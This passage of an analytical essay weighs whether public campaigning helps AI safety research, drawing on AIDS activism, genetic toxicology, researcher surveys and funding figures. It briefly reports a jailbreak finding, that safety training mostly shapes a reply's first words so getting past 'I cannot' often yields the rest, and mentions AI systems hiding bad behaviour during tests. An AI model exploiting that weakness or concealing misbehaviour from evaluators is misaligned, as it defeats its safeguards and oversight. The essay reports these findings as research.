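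Other activists thought that the experts among them had been seduced by science and had lost touch with patients. Some also resented that white men had more access to officials and leading researchers. These tensions contributed to formal splits in several cities. Epstein cites a study of ACT UP's New York chapter that described a divide between "lay expert" and "lay lay" activists. He found little or no evidence that the experts had sold out in any fundamental way, but their views had moved closer to the researchers'. A PauseAI organiser who learned enough about alignment to impress researchers could come to share their doubts about a pause and lose the trust of other protesters.

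The AIDS case is good evidence that protesters can become credible to scientists, but much weaker evidence about whether protest makes scientists credible to anyone else. ACT UP attacked the researchers' methods and motives when public trust in those researchers had already been damaged by their failure to find a cure.

AI campaigners also lack the AIDS activists' main source of power, which was that researchers needed patients for their trials. Alignment researchers need computing power and access to models, and protesters control neither. The nearest equivalent to trial participants may be the technical staff of AI companies, who could refuse to work on a project they thought dangerous.

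### The geneticists who organised their colleagues

In 1941 Charlotte Auerbach and John Michael Robson discovered in Edinburgh that mustard gas could alter genes. For the next quarter-century, geneticists used such chemicals, called mutagens, mainly as laboratory tools. In 1968 James Crow, a geneticist at the University of Wisconsin, warned of a possible "genetic emergency", in which large numbers of people would be exposed to a supposedly harmless chemical before anyone realised it was damaging the genes they passed to their children.

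In *Chemical Consequences*, Frickel (2004) describes how such warnings grew into a research field. In early 1969, Alexander Hollaender led a small group of scientists in founding the Environmental Mutagen Society. He was the former head of biology at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which still employed him to organise symposia and international work. The society had 87 members in June 1969 and 452 a year later.

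Research grew quickly too. In the subject index of the journal *Mutation Research*, entries on chemical mutagens rose from about 18 per volume in 1968 to 120 in 1972, while entries on radiation rose by only about a quarter. In 1976 Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act, which added tests for genetic damage to the requirements for new chemicals and so created a market for the field's work.

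These activists were established professionals rather than young radicals. Of the 24 people who ran the society in 1970, 70% were between 40 and 55, and 13 worked for government institutions. Several members belonged to the National Academy of Sciences. Frickel suggests that activism is less risky, and more likely to work, for people whose jobs and reputations are secure. They testified to Congress, wrote editorials, reviewed evidence on suspect chemicals and designed faster tests, but did not march.

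The society had little money at first. A foundation gave it 110 shares in an oil company, and drug and chemical companies gave roughly $6,000 for its second conference. Hollaender thought companies would resist regulation less if they had been involved from the start. Larger sums came in 1972, when the FDA and the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences agreed to support the society's information centre, which collected published results on mutagens. Universities were not yet training people in the subject, so the society helped run short workshops, beginning with three days at Brown University in 1971.

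The society presented itself as a neutral service. Its information centre answered questions from researchers, city governments and high school students. But Hollaender would not let the society join environmental groups' campaigns, and one of its committees advised against endorsing any laboratory or test. The society stayed neutral partly because its tax exemption limited its political activity. Neutrality also made it hard for chemical companies to dismiss the society as an environmental pressure group.

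Yet the society pursued political goals. For example, it set up a committee to get a legal ban on cancer-causing food additives extended to mutagens. Frickel concludes that keeping a visible distance from environmental politics gave the scientists the authority to do political work of their own.

A sister society in Japan had more trouble keeping that distance. Its representative told the Americans in 1972 that left-wing parties had used environmental problems to attack the government, and that this had made it much harder for the society to develop. The remark supports Leicht's fear of an association effect, but it is one person's account, and the representative did not say how much money or how many members the society lost.

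The American field prospered but drifted from its original purpose. Crow had called for a database of mutagens, better tests, routine screening of chemicals and the monitoring of human populations for genetic damage. The first three happened, but the monitoring mostly did not. Researchers and funders became less concerned with harm to future generations and more interested in cancer in people already alive, and the tests became a cheap way to look for chemicals that might cause it. Even Bruce Ames, whose test for mutagens had made him a hero of the environmental movement, later said that fears about chemicals were overblown, according to the Science History Institute.

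Technical safety research could succeed in the same way. Governments might require every company to test its models, and thousands of people might get jobs doing the testing, while research on preventing extinction stayed small. Campaigners would then have strengthened the field without getting the research they wanted.

### Frickel and Gross's four conditions

Scott Frickel, who wrote the history of genetic toxicology, also helped to develop a general account of how new fields arise. Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, treat such fields as the work of organised groups whose ideas meet resistance from other scholars. Luke Muehlhauser, who later studied cryonics and nanotechnology for Open Philanthropy, interviewed Frickel for MIRI about the theory. Muehlhauser (2014), in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, summarises its four propositions:

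1. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status scholars are unhappy with the main direction of their field.
2. It is more likely to succeed when it can get key resources, such as money, jobs, equipment and prestige.
3. It is more likely to succeed when it has places where members can spend time with potential recruits.
4. Its success depends on describing its ideas in ways that fit the concerns of people already in the field.

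The table gives a rough judgement of how well each case meets these conditions.

| Condition | AIDS treatment activism | Genetic toxicology | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-status backers | Partly: some doctors and statisticians already disliked strict trials | Yes: senior geneticists led it | Yes: Hinton and others, though many of their peers disagree |
| Resources | Yes: influence over trial participants, and a well-organised gay movement | Weak at first, strong from 1972 | Partly: donors and companies pay, but companies control the best models |
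| Places to recruit | Yes: ACT UP's treatment committees | Yes: Oak Ridge, workshops and conferences | Yes: company teams and programmes such as MATS |
| Suitable framing | Yes: fairer trials could also be better science | Yes: a different emphasis for each audience | Mixed: tests of existing models suit scientists better than predictions of extinction |

AI safety scores fairly well on the theory, but this is weak evidence that the field will succeed. Frickel knew the history of genetic toxicology when he helped to write the theory, so that case is not an independent test of it. AIDS activists wanted to change an existing field rather than found a new one, so the theory fits them only loosely. A good score also does not mean that a movement is right. Frickel told Muehlhauser that ideas win when their supporters organise well, and that people who denied climate change understood this before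 climate scientists did.

Public campaigning could hurt AI safety most by affecting how the field is framed. The geneticists adapted their message to each audience. One told local people in Tennessee about the family tragedy of genetic disease. Matthew Meselson of Harvard told fellow mutation researchers that they already knew enough to begin useful tests, whereas Hollaender told radiation biologists that they knew very little about chemical mutagens, which implied that there was plenty left to discover. Safety researchers can also describe their work to computer scientists as a set of interesting technical problems, but those computer scientists may already have seen the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and assume that the field is about its argument.

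### Public pressure, elite allies or sound results

Epstein thinks that AIDS activists needed political pressure at some points, but that they kept their influence because they could argue with researchers on technical grounds. In a 1992 dispute over Lyme disease, patients' groups without that expertise protested, and the organisers of a scientific conference reinstated several talks they had rejected. But a member of the programme committee said he was "damn annoyed" and that "nonscience" had no place at a scientific meeting.

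Elite allies mattered more in genetic toxicology. Its founders could reach senators and the National Academy of Sciences through people they already knew. They founded their society in early 1969, before the first Earth Day drew as many as 20 million people in 1970, so mass protest cannot explain why they organised when they did. But the large grants and the 1976 law came after Earth Day, so public concern may well have helped the field to grow. Rachel Carson had also warned a wide public about mutagens in *Silent Spring* (1962). Another possible explanation is that federal support for basic research fell by 10% in real terms between 1968 and 1971, which gave biologists a reason to take up work with obvious uses.

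Sound results were not enough to create the field. Scientists had known about chemical mutagens for nearly thirty years without organising around the danger. Allen (2005), in *Chemical consequences*, a review of Frickel's book, goes further and says that this knowledge would have been useless for founding a field without a push from society. One country's history cannot prove that, but the founders' central claim was far from established. In 1969 there was almost no direct evidence that chemicals in the environment were causing mutations that people passed on to their children. Crow himself later wrote that nobody could reliably predict from a measurement of DNA damage how it would affect human welfare generations later.

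Genetic toxicology survived despite an unproven central claim, though a similar weakness counted heavily against cryonics and molecular nanotechnology. Geneticists had useful work to do while the claim remained unproven. They could test a chemical on bacteria in two or three days at very low cost, and the result interested regulators even if nobody could say what it meant for people's grandchildren. AIDS activists likewise proposed changes that researchers could make in their next trial. Cryonicists could not show that anyone would ever be revived, and Drexler offered chemists few experiments to try.

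AIDS activists and geneticists also had more to offer established scientists than cryonicists and Drexler did. The activists could help researchers fill their trials, and genetic toxicology gave biologists a new use for their existing skills. Both movements had allies inside the relevant science, whereas cryonicists and Drexler had few.

These comparisons rest on two successes and two failures. Looking for successes also biases the evidence, because fewer historians study campaigns that achieved nothing. Frickel told Muehlhauser that he wanted to collect data on intellectual movements across many disciplines and decades, but had not yet worked out how to identify them systematically.

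## The standing of safety research among AI researchers

In June 2016, Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, and five colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which gave safety researchers practical problems of their own. Its running example was a cleaning robot. The robot might shut its eyes if its designers rewarded it for seeing no mess, or knock over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter. The paper also covered how to supervise a robot whose owner cannot check everything it does, how to let it experiment without causing damage, and how to keep it from using habits learned in an office on a factory floor. Researchers could build small versions of all five problems and try to solve them.

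Public argument at the time was mostly about Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and Amodei's team avoided that debate. They wrote in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that accidents could be discussed usefully without extreme scenarios, which could make the discussion speculative and imprecise. But the people involved were less separate than this wording suggests. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points to an October 2013 debate about strategy between Amodei, Yudkowsky and others who worried about superintelligence, when Amodei did not work in technology. In a 2017 interview that Alexander quotes, Amodei said that OpenAI's safety team so far consisted of himself and Paul Christiano, another of the paper's six authors, and praised Christiano for tying the problem to current AI.

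That approach soon produced a technique that other researchers wanted and could use even if they thought the risk of extinction from AI was nonsense. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly asking a person which of two short clips looked more like a backflip. OpenAI later used the same method to turn a language model into ChatGPT.

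### Four waves of one survey

AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group with ties to the safety community, has surveyed AI researchers four times, each time asking how much society should prioritise safety research relative to how much it does now. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first wave. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) compared the first wave with the second and third, and Alexander gives the result of the fourth. Only a random subset of participants got this question in the first three waves.

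| Year | Participants | Response rate | Answered this question | Wanted more priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 167 | 49% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 263 | 68% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 1,329 | 70% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | – | – | 72% |

Most of the rise came before the 2023 letters. When AI Impacts surveyed researchers between June and early August 2022, support had already grown by 19 of the eventual 23 points. By October 2023, after both the open letter and the extinction statement, it had grown by only 2 more. With samples of this size, the true change between those two surveys could be anything from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 8. The letters therefore do not seem to have won over many researchers, but they did not cause a collapse in support either. ChatGPT also came out between the two surveys, so even a large change would have been hard to attribute to the letters.

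The surveys cannot show the effect of earlier publicity, because *Superintelligence* had been out for two years when the first wave began. *Concrete Problems* appeared in the last days of that wave's fieldwork, so the growth after 2016 coincided with the spread of practical safety research, but also with rapid progress in AI and more talk of its dangers. Some of the growth may have come early. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a separate 2019 survey in which 68% of machine learning researchers wanted more priority for safety. The figure is not strictly comparable, because that survey defined safety as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions, which few engineers would oppose.

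According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the share of respondents who wanted safety research to get "much more" priority rose from 14% in 2016 to 33% in 2022, while the share who wanted "more" stayed at 35%. The share content with the existing level fell from 38% to 20%, and the share who wanted less fell from 13% to 11%. The two waves surveyed mostly different people, since each invited recent conference authors and the field had grown enormously in between. The whole change could therefore have come from young researchers who already took safety seriously, without anyone changing their mind.

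A researcher could want safety research to have higher priority without respecting the work that safety researchers currently do. The survey's definition of safety research was also broad, covering any AI research aimed mainly at reducing risk. Examples included formal verification (mathematical proof that a program behaves correctly), policy research and work on long-term existential risk.

In the same surveys, AI Impacts also asked how researchers judged alignment as a research problem, which is closer to what a hiring committee has to decide. It summarised an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, that a capable AI with slightly wrong goals would pursue them at the expense of things people care about. In 2022, 58% of researchers called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and in 2023, 54% did. But when AI Impacts asked in 2022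 how valuable it was to work on the problem today, only 27% rated it above other problems in AI, and 40% rated it below them.

### Supporting the research and doubting the alarm

AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts were no more dismissive of public worry in 2023, after months of headlines about extinction, than in 2022. The surveys asked how far people's concerns about future AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research, and 55% answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" in 2023, compared with 59% in 2022. If the letters had discredited safety concerns among researchers, this share should have risen.

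The 2023 figures also show that many researchers separate safety research from public alarm about AI. Since 70% want safety research to have more priority and 55% attribute public concern largely to misunderstanding, at least 25% must hold both opinions. That counts against Leicht's fear of an association effect, though the question was about the public's worries in general and did not mention campaigners.

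The share of researchers who saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction fell from 48% in 2022, before the letters, to 38% in 2023, after them. The average estimate fell from 14% to 9%, while the median stayed at 5%. Support for safety research held steady over the same period, which suggests that it does not depend closely on worry about catastrophe.

About 85% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part, and people who care about safety may have been more likely to respond. Katja Grace, who led all four surveys, answers this criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, the team paid participants, and about 95% of those who answered a question reached the end. Only about 10% said the social impacts of very capable machines had been a particular interest of theirs. Participants who had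 barely thought about those impacts gave the same median chance of extinction, 5%, as everyone else. This defends the extinction estimate well, but Grace does not report the same check for the question about priority, where people who care about safety could have raised the result by some points. They would have distorted the trend only if their share of the sample had changed between waves.

Opinion on a related question may have shifted more since then. In 2023, 35% of researchers said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys asked different questions, so comparing them gives only a rough guide to any change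 in opinion. By late 2026 researchers had also seen AI agents misbehave outside the laboratory, which could have changed their minds even without public advocacy.

### What AI experts know about safety research

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed researchers to find out whether sceptics had encountered the ideas of AI safety research at all. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a leading machine learning conference. Of the 111 who responded, about two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

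A third of participants had never heard of the alignment problem or knew only the name. The figure was 58% for "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, and 63% for "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would all find it useful to preserve themselves and gain resources. Field also asked about "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal to give an AI the wishes people would have if they were wiser and better informed, and 77% did not know it. Not knowing this last term is no serious failing, since few engineers need the idea, and 41% of the same experts were equally unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a standard tool in statistics.

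Field found that experts' beliefs fell into two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own and that people could switch off any that misbehaved. Others expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe. Experts who knew the safety literature were more often in the second group. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

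Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement, but his data support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risk was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The ten or so safety researchers in his sample, most of whom came through a fellowship in AI safety, could have produced much of the correlation on their own, because they knew the terms and strongly rejected the idea that people exaggerate the risks. Concern may also lead to familiarity, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

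The experts also read one of four short texts, including an excerpt by Russell, a vivid scenario of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and an ordinary news story about AI. None clearly changed their opinions. Participants rated Russell's text the most convincing. One objected that there was "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Field cites Vael Gates's 2022 interviews with about 100 AI experts, which found a similar preference for technical material by machine learning researchers over philosophical arguments. A popular book is therefore unlikely to change many experts' minds, but they might at least consider an experimental paper.

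As in the larger surveys, many experts in Field's sample thought that AI risk deserved attention but was exaggerated. Of those surveyed, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth held both views. Only 17% thought that safety work often wastes time.

### Objections from other academics

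Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, whose work was cited in the 2023 open letter, sharply criticised it within days. In a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, they had called the models "stochastic parrots" because they stitch together likely words without understanding them. They argued that the letter drew attention to imaginary digital minds and away from what companies were already doing: exploiting workers, taking data without permission, flooding the world with synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. They agreed with some of its proposals, such as watermarks for AI-generated material, but thought fearmongering and hype overshadowed them. They wanted regulation requiring companies to disclose what they build and holding them accountable for the results.

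Defenders of the letter can point out that it also raised propaganda and job losses. AI researchers in general also seem to share both sets of worries. In the 2023 survey, 86% thought that false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, 71% said the same of worsening inequality, and a majority gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. But these figures do not settle the four researchers' complaint about who sets the agenda, because someone can share all their worries and still sign a letter that puts them second.

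More evidence may not settle the dispute between ethics and safety researchers. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyze the arguments of guests on a popular technology podcast. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagreed mainly about what AI would become able to do and what would follow, and rarely about current facts or whether extinction would be bad. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who dismisses the danger, and Roman Yampolskiy, who considers advanced AI uncontrollable, differed on how fast capability would arrive and whether people could recover from failures. Safety research can produce evidence on questions like these. But much of the dispute between ethics and safety researchers is about priorities, such as whether an exploited worker today should matter more to a research council than a possible catastrophe in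 ten years, and evidence can't settle that.

A 2023 *Nature* editorial called doomsday talk about AI unconstructive. It argued that the image of an all-powerful machine suits technology firms because it encourages investment and a race between countries, and that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate discussion of regulation while other communities go unheard.

Alexander's essay replies to suspicions of this sort. He points out that the surveyed researchers are mostly academics with no company affiliation, and that over half of those in the 2024 wave gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similar loss of power. He also notes that Amodei held his views long before he had a company. AI Impacts adds that in 2023 academics and industry researchers both gave a median estimate of at least 5%. This is strong evidence that company marketing did not invent the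 fear. It is a weaker answer to *Nature*, because sincere executives can still crowd other people out of the discussion.

Other critics have studied how the safety community decides what to believe. In a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued that effective altruists and people who study existential risk had merged into one community, with its own web forums, career advice, forecasts and prize competitions. They argued that these activities reinforce each other. For example, a newcomer might learn about the risk from a forum, get career advice from people who believe in it and then win a prize for research that assumes it. Ahmed and colleagues argued that outsiders therefore need to understand the community's culture before they can judge its claims.

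Some insiders agree with part of this. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, the series of interviews with 17 safety experts, insularity was a common complaint, and some interviewees thought the community had relied too heavily on theoretical arguments, put people off with weird or extreme views, and pushed for an unhelpful pause. There was no consensus among them, and none came from Yudkowsky's institute, which many of them criticised. Anyone can at least read the forums or argue on them, and an outsider can check a published experiment regardless of who paid for it. But Field's results suggest that openness has not been enough, since most of the AI experts he surveyed had not picked up the community's basic vocabulary.

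In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Balint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh made the most constructive criticism of tying AI safety to existential risk. They worried that it could exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about the field's work, and turn people who doubt the extinction argument against safety measures in general. Their literature review found much practical work on existing systems, such as making them harder to fool and easier to understand. They compared this work to the way engineers make other technologies safer.

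The AI Impacts surveys offer them some support. About 70% of researchers backed a broadly defined "safety research", but far fewer thought Russell's problem should take priority over other work. People who fear extinction can reasonably reply that such a broad label could hide a drift away from their problem, like the one in genetic toxicology. No one knows how many researchers the existential framing has driven away or how many it has attracted.

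### Papers, prizes and verification

AI safety research was a small but fast-growing field before the 2023 campaign. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University estimated in 2024 that the yearly number of AI safety papers roughly quadrupled between 2017 and 2022, to about 2% of AI research. Safety papers received about twice as many citations on average as AI papers in general. These counts used a broad definition of AI safety, so they include many papers by researchers with no interest in extinction risk.

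Leading machine learning conferences have also rewarded this work. In 2025, ICLR gave one of its outstanding paper awards to a study of why people can so easily get chatbots to ignore their safety training. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that the training mostly changes the first few words of a model's answer, so an attacker who gets the model past an opening such as "I cannot" can often obtain the rest. They also showed that training could affect later parts of the answer. These findings matter regardless of one's views about superintelligence. One award is weak evidence of how the average alignment paper fares, and measuring that would require acceptance rates for safety papers and for other papers of similar quality.

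Hiring data would be better evidence of the field's standing, because a permanent post commits a department for decades. A useful measure would compare how often departments hire safety candidates and equally well-published candidates in other areas of AI. A count of new safety posts would not be enough, since universities have been hiring in every part of AI.

Other scientists also have reason to doubt the work itself. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Keivan Navaie (2026) argues that safety claims need unusually strong evidence. An ordinary AI paper can show that a system succeeds 99.9% of the time, but a safety researcher has to worry about the other 0.1%, and a system might hide its bad behaviour during the test. In a pilot study, Navaie checked ten alignment papers against five standards. Nine discussed limitations or remaining risks, four reported results for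 worst-case or adversarial conditions, and none cited a replication, outside audit or other independent test of its main claim.

This last result is less serious than it sounds. Navaie coded only ten papers, working alone, and calculated that the true share with independent verification could be as high as 28%. A new paper also cannot cite a replication that nobody has had time to do. The pilot included no papers from other parts of AI, so it cannot show that alignment research is less rigorous than other AI research. Still, having other teams repeat alarming findings would help the field persuade colleagues to accept them, and researchers could do this without settling their disagreements about campaigning.

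### Famous names and checkable results

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* to make it easier for people to voice concern about AI's most severe risks, which the introduction says they could find difficult. The signatures of Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for their work on neural networks, were meant to give scientists the safety in numbers that PauseAI's leaders describe.

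Safety research can lose the legitimacy it gains from famous scientists. Hinton and Bengio became famous for making neural networks work, so their warnings show that a serious scientist can worry about AI, but they are not evidence that any particular safety experiment is sound. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, says he is not worried, and a student who goes by reputation alone has no way to choose between his view and theirs. Famous supporters can also change their minds or say something foolish about another subject, but a result that other laboratories have reproduced would remain credible.

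The two kinds of legitimacy sometimes come from the same people. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research if necessary. John Schulman, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, signed it. In a published comment, Dawn Song defended her support by citing her team's tests, which readers can examine even if they distrust petitions. In those tests, AI agents found and exploited weaknesses in real software.

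Reviewers at the main machine learning conferences do not see who wrote a paper, so appearing at a march should not hurt an author's chances, and Hinton's support cannot make up for a weak experiment. Reviewers may still be kinder to a subject that eminent people take seriously, or harsher to one they associate with doomsday headlines. Authors lose even this partial protection when they apply for a job, because a hiring committee knows who they are and can look up what they have said in public.

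## Money and recruits for technical safety research

Hiring committees can hire only people who have already entered the field, and someone had to pay for those people's training and early research. Donations and applications have both risen enormously since 2014, but so has almost everything else connected with AI, so it is hard to tell whether public campaigning helped or hindered their growth.

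### Private donations since 2014

In 2014 MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, did nearly all the work. Together they spent $1.75 million, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). The whole field spent about $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. These totals count organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from superintelligence, including those that studied strategy rather than engineering. They also include roughly $300,000 for each company researcher working on the problem full time.

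Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015, and its grants started many small technical projects. Universities spend grants slowly, so the Centre assumed that recipients spent nothing in 2015 and 37% of the money in 2016. On that assumption, they would have spent at most $3.7 million of Musk's gift in 2016, which could account for all of the field's growth that year, although companies were also hiring. The gift came about six months after *Superintelligence* was published, and the Centre dates the field's rapid growth from that book. This is the best early example of publicity followed by money for research, but it depends on one very rich donor.

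The growth that followed owed little to campaigning. The Centre noted in 2017 that safety organisations did little outreach because they feared framing the issue badly. Over the following years, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars to persuade elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*.

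*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey of grant databases, reports how much the three main funds gave in 2023. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave about $46 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mainly from the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, gave about $30 million. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, gave about $4 million.

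The funding estimates in *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest of the field's donors, add up to about $550 million for 2025 and almost $1.8 billion expected for 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for $400 million of the first total and $1 billion of the second. Its staff give the same forecast in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* and expect the money to come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

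| Year | Estimate | What it counts | Public events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Spending by MIRI and FHI | *Superintelligence* |
| 2015 | $3.3 million | Spending by groups working explicitly on existential risk from AI | Musk's gift |
| 2016 | $6.6 million | The same | – |
| 2019 | $40 million | Spending by effective altruists on AI safety | – |
| 2023 | $80 million | Grants from three main funds | Open letter, extinction statement |
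| 2024 | $81 million | The same | – |
| 2025 | $550 million | Grants from a longer list of funders, for policy and training as well as research | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
| 2026 | $1.8 billion (expected) | The same | London march, walkouts, Downing Street rally |

Part of the jump after 2024 comes from broader counting. Coefficient Giving's $400 million includes every public grant from two of its funds, whatever the grant paid for. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of its staff, reports that the team responsible for training, events and careers advice gave away more than $150 million in 2025. The bulletin's totals also count some money twice, because funders give to one another. But some of the growth was real. Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025, more than twice its 2024 total.

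Some of the new money is available because AI companies have become so valuable. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing to the field in 2025. The bulletin forecasts that it will give $250 million in 2026, including grants for biosecurity, cybersecurity and young people's use of AI. A reader of the capacity-building essay expected another wave of donations from people who had grown rich at Anthropic. OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares would probably have risen without any campaign about extinction, so the size of these gifts is weak evidence about whether campaigning works.

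### Government and company money

Government funding is harder to add up because governments seldom separate research on catastrophic risk from other work on AI. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million (then about $125 million) for a Foundation Model Taskforce, more than a year's grants from the three main private funds. But according to the funding overview, the taskforce would work on communication about AI risk, international coordination and regulation, so the sum is not a research budget.

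The US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for safety research over 2023 and 2024, including work on monitoring AI systems and inspecting their internal workings. Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of this, so adding government and philanthropic totals counts that money twice.

The overview includes a guess that universities contributed only about $1 million a year from sources other than the usual safety donors, with a range of $220,000 to $64 million. The range is so wide because many computer scientists work on related problems, such as making systems reliable, without thinking of themselves as safety researchers.

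The overview estimates company spending by multiplying a guess at the size of each safety team by a guess at the cost per employee. The total for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the startup Conjecture is about $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The model is based on 5 to 20 safety staff at OpenAI and 10 to 40 at Anthropic, so it is out of date. Companies also began to fund outside researchers. A group including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a $10 million safety fund in October 2023, and OpenAI announced $10 million in research grants that December.

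Safety remains a small part of what these companies do. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) suggested that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

### The spring of 2023

The year of the open letters looks like the obvious place to measure what campaigning does to funding. But too much happened at once:

- **11 November 2022:** FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, filed for bankruptcy.
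- **30 November:** OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- **14 March 2023:** OpenAI released GPT-4.
- **22 March:** The Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a pause.
- **24 April:** The British government announced its £100 million.
- **30 May:** The Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction.

The British money came 33 days after the open letter. A government rarely plans and funds a new £100 million body in a month, so officials had probably begun work before the letter appeared. The letter may still have helped ministers justify the spending or influenced what the taskforce later did. ChatGPT and GPT-4 could have had the same effects, and the letter was a response to GPT-4.

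The collapse of FTX makes it harder to compare private donations before and after the letters. The overview estimates that Bankman-Fried's Future Fund gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* says the fund's closure removed several hundred million dollars a year that effective altruists had expected for their various causes. Donations after the letters could therefore have been lower than in 2022 even if the letters had impressed every remaining donor.

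Grants from the three main funds barely changed in the year after the letters, going from about $80 million in 2023 to $81 million in 2024. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* reports that Open Philanthropy's grants rose from $46 million to $64 million while the Survival and Flourishing Fund's fell from $30 million to $13 million. Staff at both funds had seen the same letters and used the same chatbots, so something particular to each fund must explain the opposite movements. One year is also a poor guide because Open Philanthropy often records multi-year grants all at once. Still, the flat total is evidence against a large, quick effect in either direction.

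Donations later rose sharply, so donors' confidence didn't collapse, but campaigning may still have done harm. Suppose progress in AI alone would have multiplied donations by ten, and campaigning cut them by a fifth. Donations would still have risen eightfold, and campaigners could have claimed credit for the increase.

Training programmes could publish daily application counts so that researchers could look for a jump after a book or a letter. Daily counts would help separate the effect of the open letter from that of ChatGPT, released almost four months earlier, but would hardly separate it from that of GPT-4, released only eight days earlier. Programmes could also ask applicants when they first considered safety research and what prompted them.

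### The size of the field

The number of people in technical safety research roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that there are about 600 full-time posts in technical research and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, up from the same author's 2022 counts of about 300 and 100.

Both counts are rough. The author looked at each organisation's website, publications and staff LinkedIn profiles, then made an intuitive guess. For earlier years in the newer count, the author assumed that every organisation had always had its present staff, so Google DeepMind is listed with 30 safety researchers in 2010. One reader who remembered the field in 2015 thought it had at most 30 people, but the analysis gives about 50. Another noticed that the author's figures rose with each revision, and calculated that the real total for 2025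 could be 50% to 100% higher.

The apparent fivefold rise in non-technical staff is also partly due to how staff were counted. The author's model shows their number growing by about 30% a year, which would slightly more than double it in three years. That is still faster than the 21% a year for technical staff, and non-technical growth sped up around 2023. The year of public warnings therefore coincided more clearly with faster growth in policy and advocacy than with faster growth in research, though governments' new interest in AI would have created policy jobs anyway.

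Technical safety research has grown more slowly than the rest of AI. A reader of one analysis estimated that the workforce making AI more capable was growing by 30% to 40% a year. If that workforce grew by 35% a year and the number of safety researchers grew by 21%, the ratio of safety researchers to these other workers would fall by about 42% in five years.

### How people enter the field

The largest survey of recruits mostly describes people who entered before the open letters. In 2023, Open Philanthropy asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or might soon, to name the four most important influences on their careers. Most of the influences they named dated from 2020 to 2022. Respondents included company employees, policy staff and students, so the results cover more than technical research.

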